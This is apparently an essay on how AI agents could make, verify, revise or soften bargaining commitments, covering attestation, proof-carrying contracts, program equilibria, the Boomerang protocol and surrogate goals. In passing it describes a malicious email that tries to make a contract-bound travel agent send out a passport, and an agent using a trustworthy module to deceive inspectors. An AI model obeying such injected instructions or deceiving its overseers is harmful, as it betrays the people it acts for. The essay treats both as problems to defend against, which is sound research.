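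If A made its commitment by training the successor, B might want proof of how A trained it. *zkLLMPoT* develops such proofs and estimates how long they would take for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times of individual operations. When other users were active on the same machine, the work took up to 70 times as long. A check that B expected to take one minute could then take over an hour, and B might not find out until it was too late to give way.

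Even a fast proof would cover only one run or one training history. Proof that the successor turned down 59 yesterday doesn't show that it will do so tomorrow, when B may word the offer differently. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that a proof about a piece of code doesn't show that the other agent is running it. B would also need attestation that the successor is running the code the proof covers.

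### Reading the commitment inside the model

Ideally, B could look inside the successor and see that it will refuse 59 however B phrases the offer. Interpretability tools might one day make this possible. But DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) warn in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents trained separately might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

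Leskelä, drawing on research up to 2020, considers designing models to be easier to understand, for example by building them from separate modules. This may make them less capable. She also doubts that the parts of an effective agent's reasoning could be separate enough to rule out deception, since an agent might use a trustworthy module to deceive. Explaining a finished model by finding which features of its training data mattered would probably be laborious. And an explanation of the successor's past decisions might not let B predict its behavior in a particular negotiation, especially if A is more capable and wants to mislead B.

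Leskelä thinks this could change as AI systems improve. They might redesign themselves to be more readable if doing so brought them more trade. Early systems would then be poor at making credible commitments, even if they were superhuman in other ways, and their successors would be much better at it.

### Putting the limit outside the model

B doesn't need to understand the successor if something else prevents the successor from accepting less than 60. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose such a system. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, but can't inspect the agent.

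The two sides sign a contract in a formal language. Some of its clauses must hold at every moment: the agent may spend at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 by a model and prompt that both sides have agreed on. The contract's goal is to have all three nights booked and the visa granted, and reaching it releases a €300 payment to the agency.

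The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the payment. Before signing, both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to carry out an operation, such as booking a hotel. Each request must include a mathematical proof that the clauses will hold throughout the operation.

The Airlock uses the contract, a model of what the operation might do, and what the agent can see to work out what the agent has to prove. The proof must cover every outcome the model allows and every hidden fact consistent with the agent's information. A small program checks it. If the proof is wrong, nothing happens except that the agent gets an error message and can try again. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is much easier.

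In the example, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and this fails too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

The world may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the Airlock keeps checking the situation and can step in to keep the clauses true or end the contract. Each proof has to allow for a stated number of these interventions and expires after that many.

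A could commit to 60 with a contract of this kind by including a clause that requires every deal to give A at least 60 units. To accept 40, the successor would have to prove the false statement that 40 is at least 60. B would only need to read the contract, review the evidence that supports it and attest the Airlock. Finding proofs is slow, but it would happen later and so wouldn't add to the verification delay.

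Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The payment can go out only if the goal has been reached, and if there is a deadline, the contract starts to settle or terminate by then. These guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The models of the operations cover everything the operations might do.
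- The Airlock's own interventions start the contract properly and keep its clauses true.
- The Airlock runs as designed.
- Its records match the world.
- The clauses express what the parties actually want.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

None of these assumptions requires trusting the agent, but some are hard to satisfy. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. For A's commitment, the last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because it would have to apply to A as well as to the successor. If A could still sign a deal itself, B could ignore the Airlock and deal with A directly. B would also need to check when the contract ends, because A could accept 40 the next day.

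The current version covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the case of several agents acting on shared resources, which is A and B's situation, to a second paper. If A and B each had an Airlock and a contract to demand 60, they would still end up in conflict even if both Airlocks worked perfectly. Ciliberto and colleagues also haven't yet measured the system's overhead or whether agents can find the proofs in time.

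### Letting an inspector in

An agent may refuse to be inspected because the inspector would learn too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries that dispute a territory, where only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose war would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A strong country 2 would then accept no less than 0.7 of the territory, while a weak one would settle for 0.3. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers 0.3, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

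Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but it keeps them out because they would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack. The two countries then go to war and end up with 0.7 and 0.1 on average, when they could have divided the whole territory.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country 2 discloses its strength only if country 1 has made suitable commitments. Country 1 might commit not to attack the weak point, and to give 80% of the territory to country 2 if country 2 turns out to be strong. Both would then do better than in war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents who can disclose conditionally in this way can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. There are many such equilibria, though, and the proof doesn't determine which one the agents will choose.

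A faces a similar difficulty if its successor's code reveals something private, such as how much computing capacity A needs. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what each agent's commitments imply, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else that the other side refused to disclose.

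Schlegel and Sun study a related ability, forgetting in a way that others can verify. They imagine two hostile countries that each send a general to examine the other's weapons. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither can use it in an attack. A language model could do the same by examining secret material inside a trusted execution environment that deletes everything except the conclusion. B could send in a copy of itself to read all of A's successor, and the copy would report only that the successor refuses anything under 60.

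DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that A would still have to show that the code in the box governs what A does. Attestation could help. They also note that different developers may build incompatible commitment devices, and they didn't think any AI system in 2023 was transparent enough for the scheme.

### Refusing to look

Faster checks help only if the agents want to use them, and in DiGiovanni's model an agent may block news of the other's commitments until it can prove its own. Suppose A wants to split evenly with any agent that will do the same, but can't prove this commitment until 1:00. B could commit to demanding 60 at 12:10 and send A an attestation a second later. A would then do best to take 40. Because A's preferred policy takes longer to prove than a flat demand, quick verification would have helped B exploit A.

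A can prevent this by closing its information channel, which might be a server that both agents trust to pass on news of commitments. If B knows the channel is closed until 1:00, it can't expect to influence A by committing at 12:10.

A haggling example from Schlegel and Sun follows the same logic. A buyer offers $4,000 for a rug that is worth $12,000 to him, and the seller asks for $10,000 but would accept $2,000. Each thinks the other might be too stubborn to ever give in. In equilibrium, both pretend to be stubborn and hold out for a random length of time. On average, a bargainer who is only pretending gains no more than the $2,000 that either side would get by giving in at once, so delay wastes most of the $10,000 in total gains that a sale could create.

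Suppose the buyer can make himself forget how long they have been haggling, in a way the seller can see. Her persistence can then no longer convince him that she is stubborn, and there is an equilibrium in which he always offers $4,000 and she gives in.

This works because only the buyer can forget. B may have a slow policy of its own to protect, or may want to be the agent that can't be influenced. If both agents close their channels, as DiGiovanni fears, they return to the original 60/40 game. A one-second attestation then makes no difference, because neither agent will receive it in time.

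B also has to be able to verify that A has closed a channel. Otherwise A could claim to have closed it while secretly listening, and B, suspecting this, might lock in 60 anyway. Ciliberto and colleagues run agents in a sandbox with no network access, except to the model's provider if the contract allows it. Attesting a sandbox like this might convince B that no message can get through, but B would also have to trust the provider.

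### Easier threats

Easier verification helps agents that want to make threats as well as those that want to cooperate. Leskelä expected threats to be harder to make credible because the target can decline to take part in a check that requires substantial resources. She compares this to the difficulty a kidnapper would have in hiring a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. If checking takes a second and almost no resources, the target has less excuse for remaining ignorant, and it may learn of the threat from someone else who has checked.

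Proof-carrying contracts might also favour crude demands, since "accept nothing under 60" is a single inequality that B can read at a glance. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make threats more credible, and suggest that certain contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before anyone could use an Airlock to enforce them. Leskelä similarly hopes that a jointly built arbitrator could apply some minimal rule against aggression when deciding which commitments to verify.

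Such restrictions would be hard to write for the 60/40 game, because a demand for 60 may be extortion or may come from an agent that believes 60 is its fair share, and the contract would look the same either way.

### Which commitment came first

If A and B both lock in 60, each can give the other a valid attestation. The attestations prove what both successors will do, but not which agent committed first.

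Secure hardware can help establish the time. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), Intel's and AMD's systems for protecting whole virtual machines include safeguards against an operator who tampers with the clock. A public ledger could also record the order of commitments, though Schlegel and Sun point out that someone sending a transaction to a blockchain doesn't know where in the order it will land. But even a perfect record of times wouldn't release B from its commitment. It would help only if B had committed to give way to any earlier demand, and a rule that the earlier demand wins would give both agents a stronger reason to hurry.

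A trusted server could make it irrelevant which agent commits first. Each agent would send the server a sealed demand, and at a set time the server would lock in both demands and reveal them together. If only one demand arrived, the server would return it unopened. Neither agent would gain by sending its demand early, so both could use the whole period to think. Economists have similarly proposed that stock exchanges process orders in batches, so that traders gain nothing from being a microsecond faster.

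Attestation would let the agents check the server without trusting whoever runs it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a shared machine for parties that distrust one another, which takes about 4.4 milliseconds to produce an attestation report. The machine handles requests one at a time, so when ten arrive together, the last takes about 44 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters if the server opens all the demands at a fixed time.

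But the server doesn't help the agents choose compatible demands. Neither sees the other's demand before sending its own, so they are playing the 60/40 game, which has a 4% risk of conflict in equilibrium. That risk is much lower than the 19% for two racing agents with a ten-minute delay, but higher than the 0.04% for racing agents who can attest in about a second. The server is therefore most useful when verification is slow or when a race would leave the agents no time to think.

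Both agents also have to use the server before committing anywhere else. If A locks in 60 on its own machine and shows B the attestation before either has sent a demand, B can only send 40 or accept conflict. B could prevent this by accepting messages only from the server, as long as A knew about this restriction in advance.

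## Making commitments conditional or revisable

Faster verification would let B learn of A's demand before locking in its own. Another approach is to change what the agents can do once they find out that both have locked in 60. In the simplest version, A demands 60 but will settle for 40 if it learns that B has locked in 60 too.

### Backing down when demands clash

A's commitment is *revisable* if A retreats to 40 on seeing that it clashes with B's, and *rigid* if it has no such exception. If B's commitment is rigid, A takes 40. If both commitments are revisable, both agents retreat to 40 and split the remaining 20 units, so each gets 50. Two agents with revisable commitments therefore lose nothing when they clash only because of bad timing, as Schelling's letter writers did.

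But this runs into the Center on Long-Term Risk's objection that B can exploit A's willingness to retreat. The table lists A's units first.

| | B is rigid | B is revisable |
|---|---|---|
| **A is rigid** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A is revisable** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

These are the payoffs of the 60/40 game, with "rigid" in place of a demand for 60. The agents play the original game one step earlier, when they choose whether they will be able to withdraw. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent is rigid one time in five, so conflict again occurs in 4% of encounters.

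### Backing down only for an agent that would do the same

A can add the condition that it will retreat only if B's commitment is also revisable. If B's commitment is rigid, A now holds to 60 and both get nothing, so B no longer gains by being rigid.

But this condition is hard to sustain, because an agent that retreats for everyone also gets 50 against A, and gets 40 instead of nothing against a rigid agent. Agents therefore have a reason to drop the condition, and if enough of them do, being rigid becomes advantageous again. A stricter rule avoids this. Suppose A is *reciprocal*, meaning it retreats only for an agent that follows the same rule. A then keeps its 60 against an agent that retreats for everyone. The table shows what an agent gets from each rule.

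| The agent's own rule | Other is rigid | Other is revisable | Other is reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rigid** | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| **Revisable** | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| **Reciprocal** | 0 | 60 | 50 |

The reciprocal rule never does worse than the rigid one, and it does better when two reciprocal agents meet. If neither agent expects to meet a rigid one, the reciprocal rule also does better than the revisable one, and the two agents split the resource evenly. The reciprocal rule does badly only against an agent that will be rigid regardless, because refusing that agent loses 40 units and can't deter it.

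For this to work, each agent has to verify the other's rule as well as its demand while it can still retreat. Suppose reciprocal agents keep demanding 60 when they can't finish the check, and the check either works for both or fails for both. If it works with probability *v*, two reciprocal agents average 50*v* each. An agent could get a guaranteed 40 by being revisable instead, so the reciprocal rule is better against another reciprocal agent only if *v* is above 80%. At 90%, one encounter in ten ends in conflict. Retreating when the check fails would prevent these conflicts, but then an agent could get 60 by being rigid and making its rule hard to verify.

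### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) works out what rules of this kind can achieve in general. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a *program equilibrium*, even though the players meet only once.

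The same device works in other games. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any outcome that the players can reach by choosing or randomising separately, as long as it gives each player at least a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Each program plays its part in the chosen outcome if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its minimum.

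In the 60/40 game, the worst A can do to B is demand 60, which still leaves B 40. Programs can therefore sustain any average division from 60–40 to 40–60. They can also sustain a lot of conflict. For example, two identical programs could each demand 60 about 45% of the time, collide in 20% of encounters, and average only 40 units each. Neither agent would gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would respond by demanding 60. In Nash's demand game, programs can sustain any division, because A can leave B with nothing by demanding all 100 units.

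So the theorem doesn't determine which split the agents will choose, and they may guess wrong. If A submits a program for a 60–40 division and B submits one for an even split, the texts don't match, so each program punishes the other by demanding 60, and the agents end up in conflict. The same would happen if both programs were written for an even split but one contained an extra space.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria like Tennenholtz's "very brittle". They study programs that run the other program instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. An earlier program of this kind, from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. The unconditional cooperation keeps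 two such programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

A version for the 60/40 game would demand 40 with a small probability and otherwise copy the opponent's demand. An opponent would get 50 units by demanding 40 but almost nothing by demanding 60. Extra spaces in a program's code would no longer matter. But an agent that believes its fair share is 60 would have no reason to submit such a program, since copying builds in an even split.

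### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) replaces programs with *commitment devices*, which can be anything that determines a player's action based on the device the other player has picked. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives.

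The flexible lawyer follows the reciprocal rule, but in an easier game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, aggression is already the best response to a tough lawyer, so the flexible lawyer loses nothing by carrying out the threat. But an agent that holds out against a rigid one in the 60/40 game gives up 40 units.

Kalai and his co-authors require each player's commitment device to respond to the other player's device, not to the resulting action, because commitments that respond to actions can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Bargaining agents could make contradictory commitments too. Suppose A and B can each demand either 40 or 60. If A commits to matching B's demand and B commits to making whichever demand A doesn't make, no pair of demands satisfies both commitments.

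"A Commitment Folk Theorem" (Kalai et al., 2010) constructs one set of conditional commitment devices for any two-player game with a finite number of actions. In equilibrium, these devices can produce every outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other can force on it. Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game. The result goes further than Tennenholtz's because it includes outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices, which matters when they can't divide what they are bargaining over.

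Kalai and colleagues show how two players could hold a lottery without trusting anyone to run it. Each signs a contract and submits a sealed number, either 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first player gets the item, and otherwise the second does. A player that picks its number at random has an even chance of getting the item, whatever the other submits. In place of the sealed number, each player can openly submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only the player that built the number knows how many prime factors it has, but that player can easily prove it later by revealing them.

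Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among these many equilibria remains difficult. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a huge supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. That is fairly likely if the two can talk, but hard to imagine otherwise. AI agents could also talk before choosing their devices, but an agent that risks losing a race has a reason to commit before the conversation starts. Renegotiation programs, which leave the demands unchanged and act only after they clash, don't require the agents to agree on a split.

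### Paying to withdraw

An agent could be allowed to back out of a commitment by paying a penalty. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed this for contracts between software agents in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*. The contract sets a penalty for each side, and either can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. The contract is binding in practice if the penalties are very high and easy to ignore if they are very low.

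Conditional or revisable commitments let agents respond to events such as a breakdown or a better offer. It is hard to write a contract that covers every case, because agents may not foresee every event and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. An agent that is the only one to observe an event may also lie about it. If the contract instead lets agents leave by paying a penalty, each agent decides for itself whether to leave, and nobody has to verify its reasons.

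Agents may still stay in a contract when they ought to leave. Suppose A receives an outside offer worth 8 units more than its contract with B, and the penalty for leaving is 5. A would gain 3 by leaving. But if B left first, A could take the offer and collect B's penalty, for a gain of 13. If A must decide before B, it will stay whenever it thinks B's chance of leaving is above 3/13, or about 23%. When both decide at once, each may wait for the other, and a contract that neither wants can survive. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts with penalties can still leave both sides better off on average than binding ones, and can make deals possible that neither side would otherwise accept.

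Both sides have agreed to these contracts, whereas A's demand for 60 is one-sided. Paying B a penalty would make A's position worse. If A had to give B 5 units when it backed down, A would end up with 35 and B with 65, so B would have even more reason to hold out. Schelling's house buyer avoided this problem by making his bet with a third party.

### When both agents know the price of retreat

In Crawford's model, bargainers learn their revocation costs only after making their demands, which leads to conflict. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) instead assumes that both bargainers know these costs from the start and that the costs rise the further an agent backs down. It builds on a 1996 model by Abhinay Muthoo, in which an agent's share increases with its marginal cost of backing down.

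Suppose A pays *k*ᴬ for every unit by which it falls short of its demand, and B pays *k*ᴮ. In Dutta's model, the demands then add up to exactly 100 in equilibrium, and A's share of the whole lies between

*k*ᴬ/(1 + *k*ᴬ + *k*ᴮ) and (1 + *k*ᴬ)/(1 + *k*ᴬ + *k*ᴮ).

| A's cost per unit conceded | B's cost per unit conceded | Units A can get in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 |
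| 3 | 3 | 43 to 57 |
| 30 | 10 | 73 to 76 |

Very unequal splits fail because the side left with little has little to lose by holding out for more. For the case in the first row, suppose that A demands 80 and B demands 20. If B instead demands 41, the demands exceed 100 by 21. B would then lose 21 units by retreating to 20, more than it would receive, so it will hold firm. If A retreats, it receives 59 and loses 21, which leaves it 38. A therefore gives way, and B ends up with 41.

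An agent that raises its own cost of backing down gains a larger share. If A raises its cost from 1 to 3, its range moves from 33–67 to 60–80, and if B then does the same, the range is centered on 50 again. Nothing is wasted in equilibrium, because neither agent backs down and so neither incurs the cost. But this requires both agents to know the costs before they make their demands. If each secretly raised its cost to 3 and demanded 75, backing down would cost 150 units, and neither would do it.

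Dutta's later model lets agents make new demands after a failed round. Some of its equilibria involve delay, and in these the agents can start with extreme demands and gradually soften them. Dutta finds a limit on how long the delay can last.

### Commitments that rarely hold

Even a commitment that almost always fails can influence the split. In May 2015, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared that his government would not back down on pensions or labour rules. In July he conceded on both in a preliminary agreement with Greece's creditors. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, asks why negotiators make announcements that most observers don't believe.

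Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. Each announces a demand and tries to commit to it, but each attempt has only a 1% chance of working. If the demands overlap, an agent whose attempt failed can insist on its demand or compromise, and two agents that compromise meet halfway. When both demand 50.5, an agent that insists gains half a unit if the other compromises, which happens 99% of the time. If the other is committed, the insisting agent loses the 49.5 units it could have accepted. The expected gain and expected loss are both 0.495 units, so insisting and compromising are equally good. With a larger overlap, at least one agent would do better by insisting.

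The agents therefore ask for slightly too much, nearly always compromise, and end up in conflict about once in 10,000 encounters. Their small chance of being committed still determines how far each can push. If both sides' attempts to commit rarely work, but A's work three times as often as B's, A gets about three quarters of the resource. More generally, Tatur proves that as commitments weaken, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, adjusted for how well each side can commit and haggle.

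This outcome is much better than in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, where commitment attempts that worked 90% of the time led to conflict in 81% of encounters. Commitments cause little harm here because they are weak. AI agents that can lock in a demand by changing their code may make strong commitments that cause much more harm.

### Commitments that expire

An expiry date also limits the damage from a clash. In the model by Miettinen and Perea, agents take turns making offers, and each can commit to a minimum share for one round at a time. The proposer gains nothing by committing. The responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather concede than wait for the next round. They agree at once, and the responder gets the larger share. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% and there are many possible rounds, the responder gets about 53 units out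 of 100.

Both agents in that model know whose turn it is and when the commitments will end. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) considers commitments that last for an unpredictable time. The agents commit to incompatible demands and reach a deal only once one commitment lapses. Until then they are in a *war of attrition*, a contest in which both lose by waiting and each hopes to outlast the other.

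In a simplified example, A and B have each committed to demanding 60 of 100 units. Each commitment lasts ten hours on average, and the agent whose commitment lapses first accepts 40. The first lapse comes after five hours on average. If the resource loses 1% of its remaining value per hour, the agents lose about 5% of it to delay, and each receives nearly 48 units on average. If the commitments were permanent, both agents would get nothing.

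Ellingsen and Miettinen find that terms become more equal as commitments decay faster. One likely reason is that an agent has less to lose by waiting when its opponent's commitment will probably lapse soon. An agent gets a larger share on average if it is more patient, tolerates more risk or has a more durable commitment, so it has a reason to make its own commitments last longer than its opponent's. Expiry also helps only when conflict takes the form of delay. If a clash leads to an attack within the first hour, a commitment that lapses after five hours lapses too late to prevent the attack.

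### The Boomerang protocol

A proposed protocol called Boomerang would give agents time to withdraw a commitment before it became binding. The name refers to the drivers in Chicken. A driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, but it comes back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it. The protocol has four rules:

1. **Every commitment begins as tentative.** It becomes binding at its *freeze time*, a fixed period after the agent publishes it. Agents can't shorten this period, because they would then race to end it.
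2. **Agents seal their final decisions.** Before the freeze time, an agent submits a hash of its decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. It adds a random number first, so that nobody can identify the decision by hashing every possibility. It reveals the decision after the freeze time. Anyone who learns the decision earlier can cancel the commitment.
3. **Only the later agent can make its decision depend on the other's.** An agent may do this only if its own freeze time comes after the other's.
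4. **The later agent can offer the earlier one the same right.** The earlier agent is free to refuse it.

Suppose the tentative period is an hour and verification takes ten minutes. A publishes a demand for 60 at noon, and B, which hasn't yet verified this, publishes its own demand for 60 at 12:05. By 12:15 both know that their demands conflict. A's freeze time is 1:00 and B's is 1:05. A seals a decision to keep its demand, and B seals a decision to withdraw if A keeps its demand. When they reveal these decisions, A gets 60 and B gets 40. The verification delay does no harm because it is much shorter than the tentative period.

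B could seal an unconditional decision to keep its demand, hoping that A will give way. But both agents know that A moved first and that only B can use the conditional option, so it is natural for both to expect B to give way.

The power to cancel a leaked commitment prevents a new race to commit first. If A could prove to B at 12:20 that it had already sealed a decision to keep its demand, A would in effect be committed forty minutes early, and B would want to do the same first. Under the second rule, B could use A's proof to cancel A's commitment, so A would have no reason to show it. A could try to get around this by announcing its decision and paying a reliable third party to seal it. Since the third party would keep the random number secret, B couldn't prove what A had sealed, but might believe the announcement anyway.

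The fourth rule lets agents improve on a hasty result. Suppose B realises at 12:30 that the two agents could get 110 units' worth of work from the computing cluster by scheduling their jobs together, with 63 for A and 47 for B. B publishes a tentative commitment to this plan, which will freeze at 1:30. A would give up its demand for 60 only if it were sure that B would go through with the plan. Because A's freeze time comes first, the third rule stops A from making its decision depend on B's, so A needs B's permission. A might refuse in the hope of a better offer. If they haggled until just before A's freeze time, they might miss the deal, so the protocol may also need a deadline for new offers.

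Boomerang still rewards the agent that publishes first, but it confines the race to the start, when a hasty commitment does less damage because the agents have an hour to examine it. An agent that wants to think before making any demand may still end up with 40.

The protocol also needs an institution or network that all the agents use, such as an international body or a blockchain, to record when each commitment was published and enforce the rules. Committing there has to be easier or more credible than committing elsewhere. Otherwise A could skip the tentative period by committing on its own hardware, just as it could bypass the trusted server. Other agents could penalise commitments made outside the system, but each would rather leave this to others. The agents might accept the rules more readily early on, before any of them knows whether it would gain from being able to commit ruthlessly.

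### Committing in stages

Agents could also commit to part of a position and leave the rest open. Kalai and colleagues suggest studying devices that only narrow a player's choices, with levels of commitment that rise over time. For instance, A and B might each start by ruling out anything below 45 units. These commitments are compatible and leave only 10 units to settle. If each then has to choose between demanding 55 and 45 without seeing the other's choice, the risk of conflict in equilibrium is 1% by Connell and Rasmusen's formula, compared with 4% in the 60/40 game. This depends on the first commitments being modest, because an agent that opens by ruling out anything below 60 has already made the same demand as in the 60/40 game.

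Parties can also agree on terms for a limited time. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses a deal between major powers that covers only the resources they are likely to use in the next 20 years or so, with renegotiation near the end of that period. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after 30 years, may have been possible only because its signatories didn't have to settle everything at once. But if one side has grown stronger by the time of the review, the new terms will favour it. Both sides can foresee this, so they may race to become the stronger one, and the original deal may collapse.

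### What waiting can cost

The remedies so far are all meant to give agents more time or information before they are finally bound. But Forethought points out that some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

Its main example concerns the United States and China before an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In the example, each country has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas agreeing in advance to share would give each 5,000.

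Both countries prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. A country with a better chance than that will refuse an even split, and one that is certain to win has no selfish reason to share at all. On average, the gains from a deal shrink as the two sides learn more. An AI agent that delayed committing until it had thoroughly inspected the other might face the same problem, since the inspection could reveal which of them would win a fight.

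An early deal also has to hold after the uncertainty is gone, when the stronger side would gain by breaking it. Forethought is unsure whether any mechanism could enforce such a deal between major powers, though it is more hopeful than not. It also worries that people will make enormous, permanent decisions before they understand them. For early deals more generally, it considers limiting how much anyone can commit, such as to 10% of their eventual claim. It also considers a clause that cancels the deal if an AI model chosen in advance later judges that one side had seriously misunderstood the terms.

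Such a clause would have to distinguish a mistake from bad luck. Whoever ends up worse off under an insurance deal will wish they hadn't made it, even if it was sensible at the time. If A could withdraw from an agreement to share equally as soon as it learned that it was the stronger agent, the agreement would give B no protection.

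## Keeping the demands but lowering the cost of conflict

Conditional and revisable commitments work by getting at least one agent to give up its demand in time. Another kind of remedy keeps the demands but makes conflict over them less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

As with the graded penalty for overlapping demands, the danger is that agents will demand more when conflict is less harmful. Suppose that in the 60/40 game, each agent loses 50 units it already has in a conflict, instead of gaining nothing. Demanding 60 and demanding 40 then yield the same average when the other agent demands 60 one time in ten. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore demands 60 that often and averages 49 units.

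Now suppose the agents find a way to clash without losing those 50 units. If they then choose new demands, they are back in the original game, where each demands 60 one time in five and averages 48, so making conflict less damaging has left both worse off. They gain only if they keep making the demands they would have made when a clash still lost them the 50 units.

| | How often each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Average units per agent |
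|---|---|---|---|
| A clash costs each agent 50 | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| A clash costs nothing, and the agents bargain afresh | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| A clash costs nothing, and the demands stay as they were | 10% | 1% | 49.5 |

The last row is a simple safe Pareto improvement. The agents make the same demands as before, and the only change is that conflict is less harmful when those demands are incompatible, so neither agent can end up worse off, whatever the demands were.

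But the last row isn't stable by itself. If B demands 60 only one time in ten and a clash causes no losses, A averages 54 by demanding 60 and 49 by demanding 40, so A has a reason to demand 60 every time. It is hard to make conflict less damaging without giving either agent a reason to demand more.

### Telling delegates to treat a harmless clash as a war

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the general idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Both want to annex the desert between them, where geologists have found oil. Each can send its army or only its leader, and can either demand the desert or refrain. A country that leaves its army at home risks invasion, so both will use their armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

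Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. The parliaments don't know what the commissions will do, and may not even be able to put probabilities on it. They can still improve the outcome if both tell their commissions to send only the leader and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

The commissions now face the same choice as before, but with leaders in place of armies. A commission that would have demanded the desert with an army should now demand it with leaders, and one that would have given way should still give way. If both demand the desert, the clash does no harm. Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other doing the same, because otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

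This argument assumes two things about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play *isomorphic* games alike, meaning games that differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each player's payoffs. Given these assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the new instructions are certain to be at least as good for both countries as the old ones. Finding such instructions may be hard, though. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has any is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

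Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot would steal from it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner could forbid theft, and the guarding would stop. But the robots also have to choose between two projects, and their owners disagree about which is better. Without theft, the first robot would value the projects differently, which might change the robots' choice. The owner therefore also tells the robot to value each project as it did before the ban.

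### Surrogate goals

An agent can make a similar change to itself or its successor by adding a *surrogate goal*, an extra aim that others can threaten in place of what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose B wants 20 units from A and threatens to wreck A's data centre if A refuses. B would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat. A now builds a successor that also hates it when B spends computing time calculating digits of pi, something A doesn't care about. B can threaten to do that instead, and would lose 9.9 units by carrying it out.

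If the successor gives in to either threat 70% of the time, B averages 11 units by threatening the data centre (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10) and 11.03 by threatening to calculate pi, so B chooses the harmless threat. When the successor refuses, B wastes some computing time and the data centre survives.

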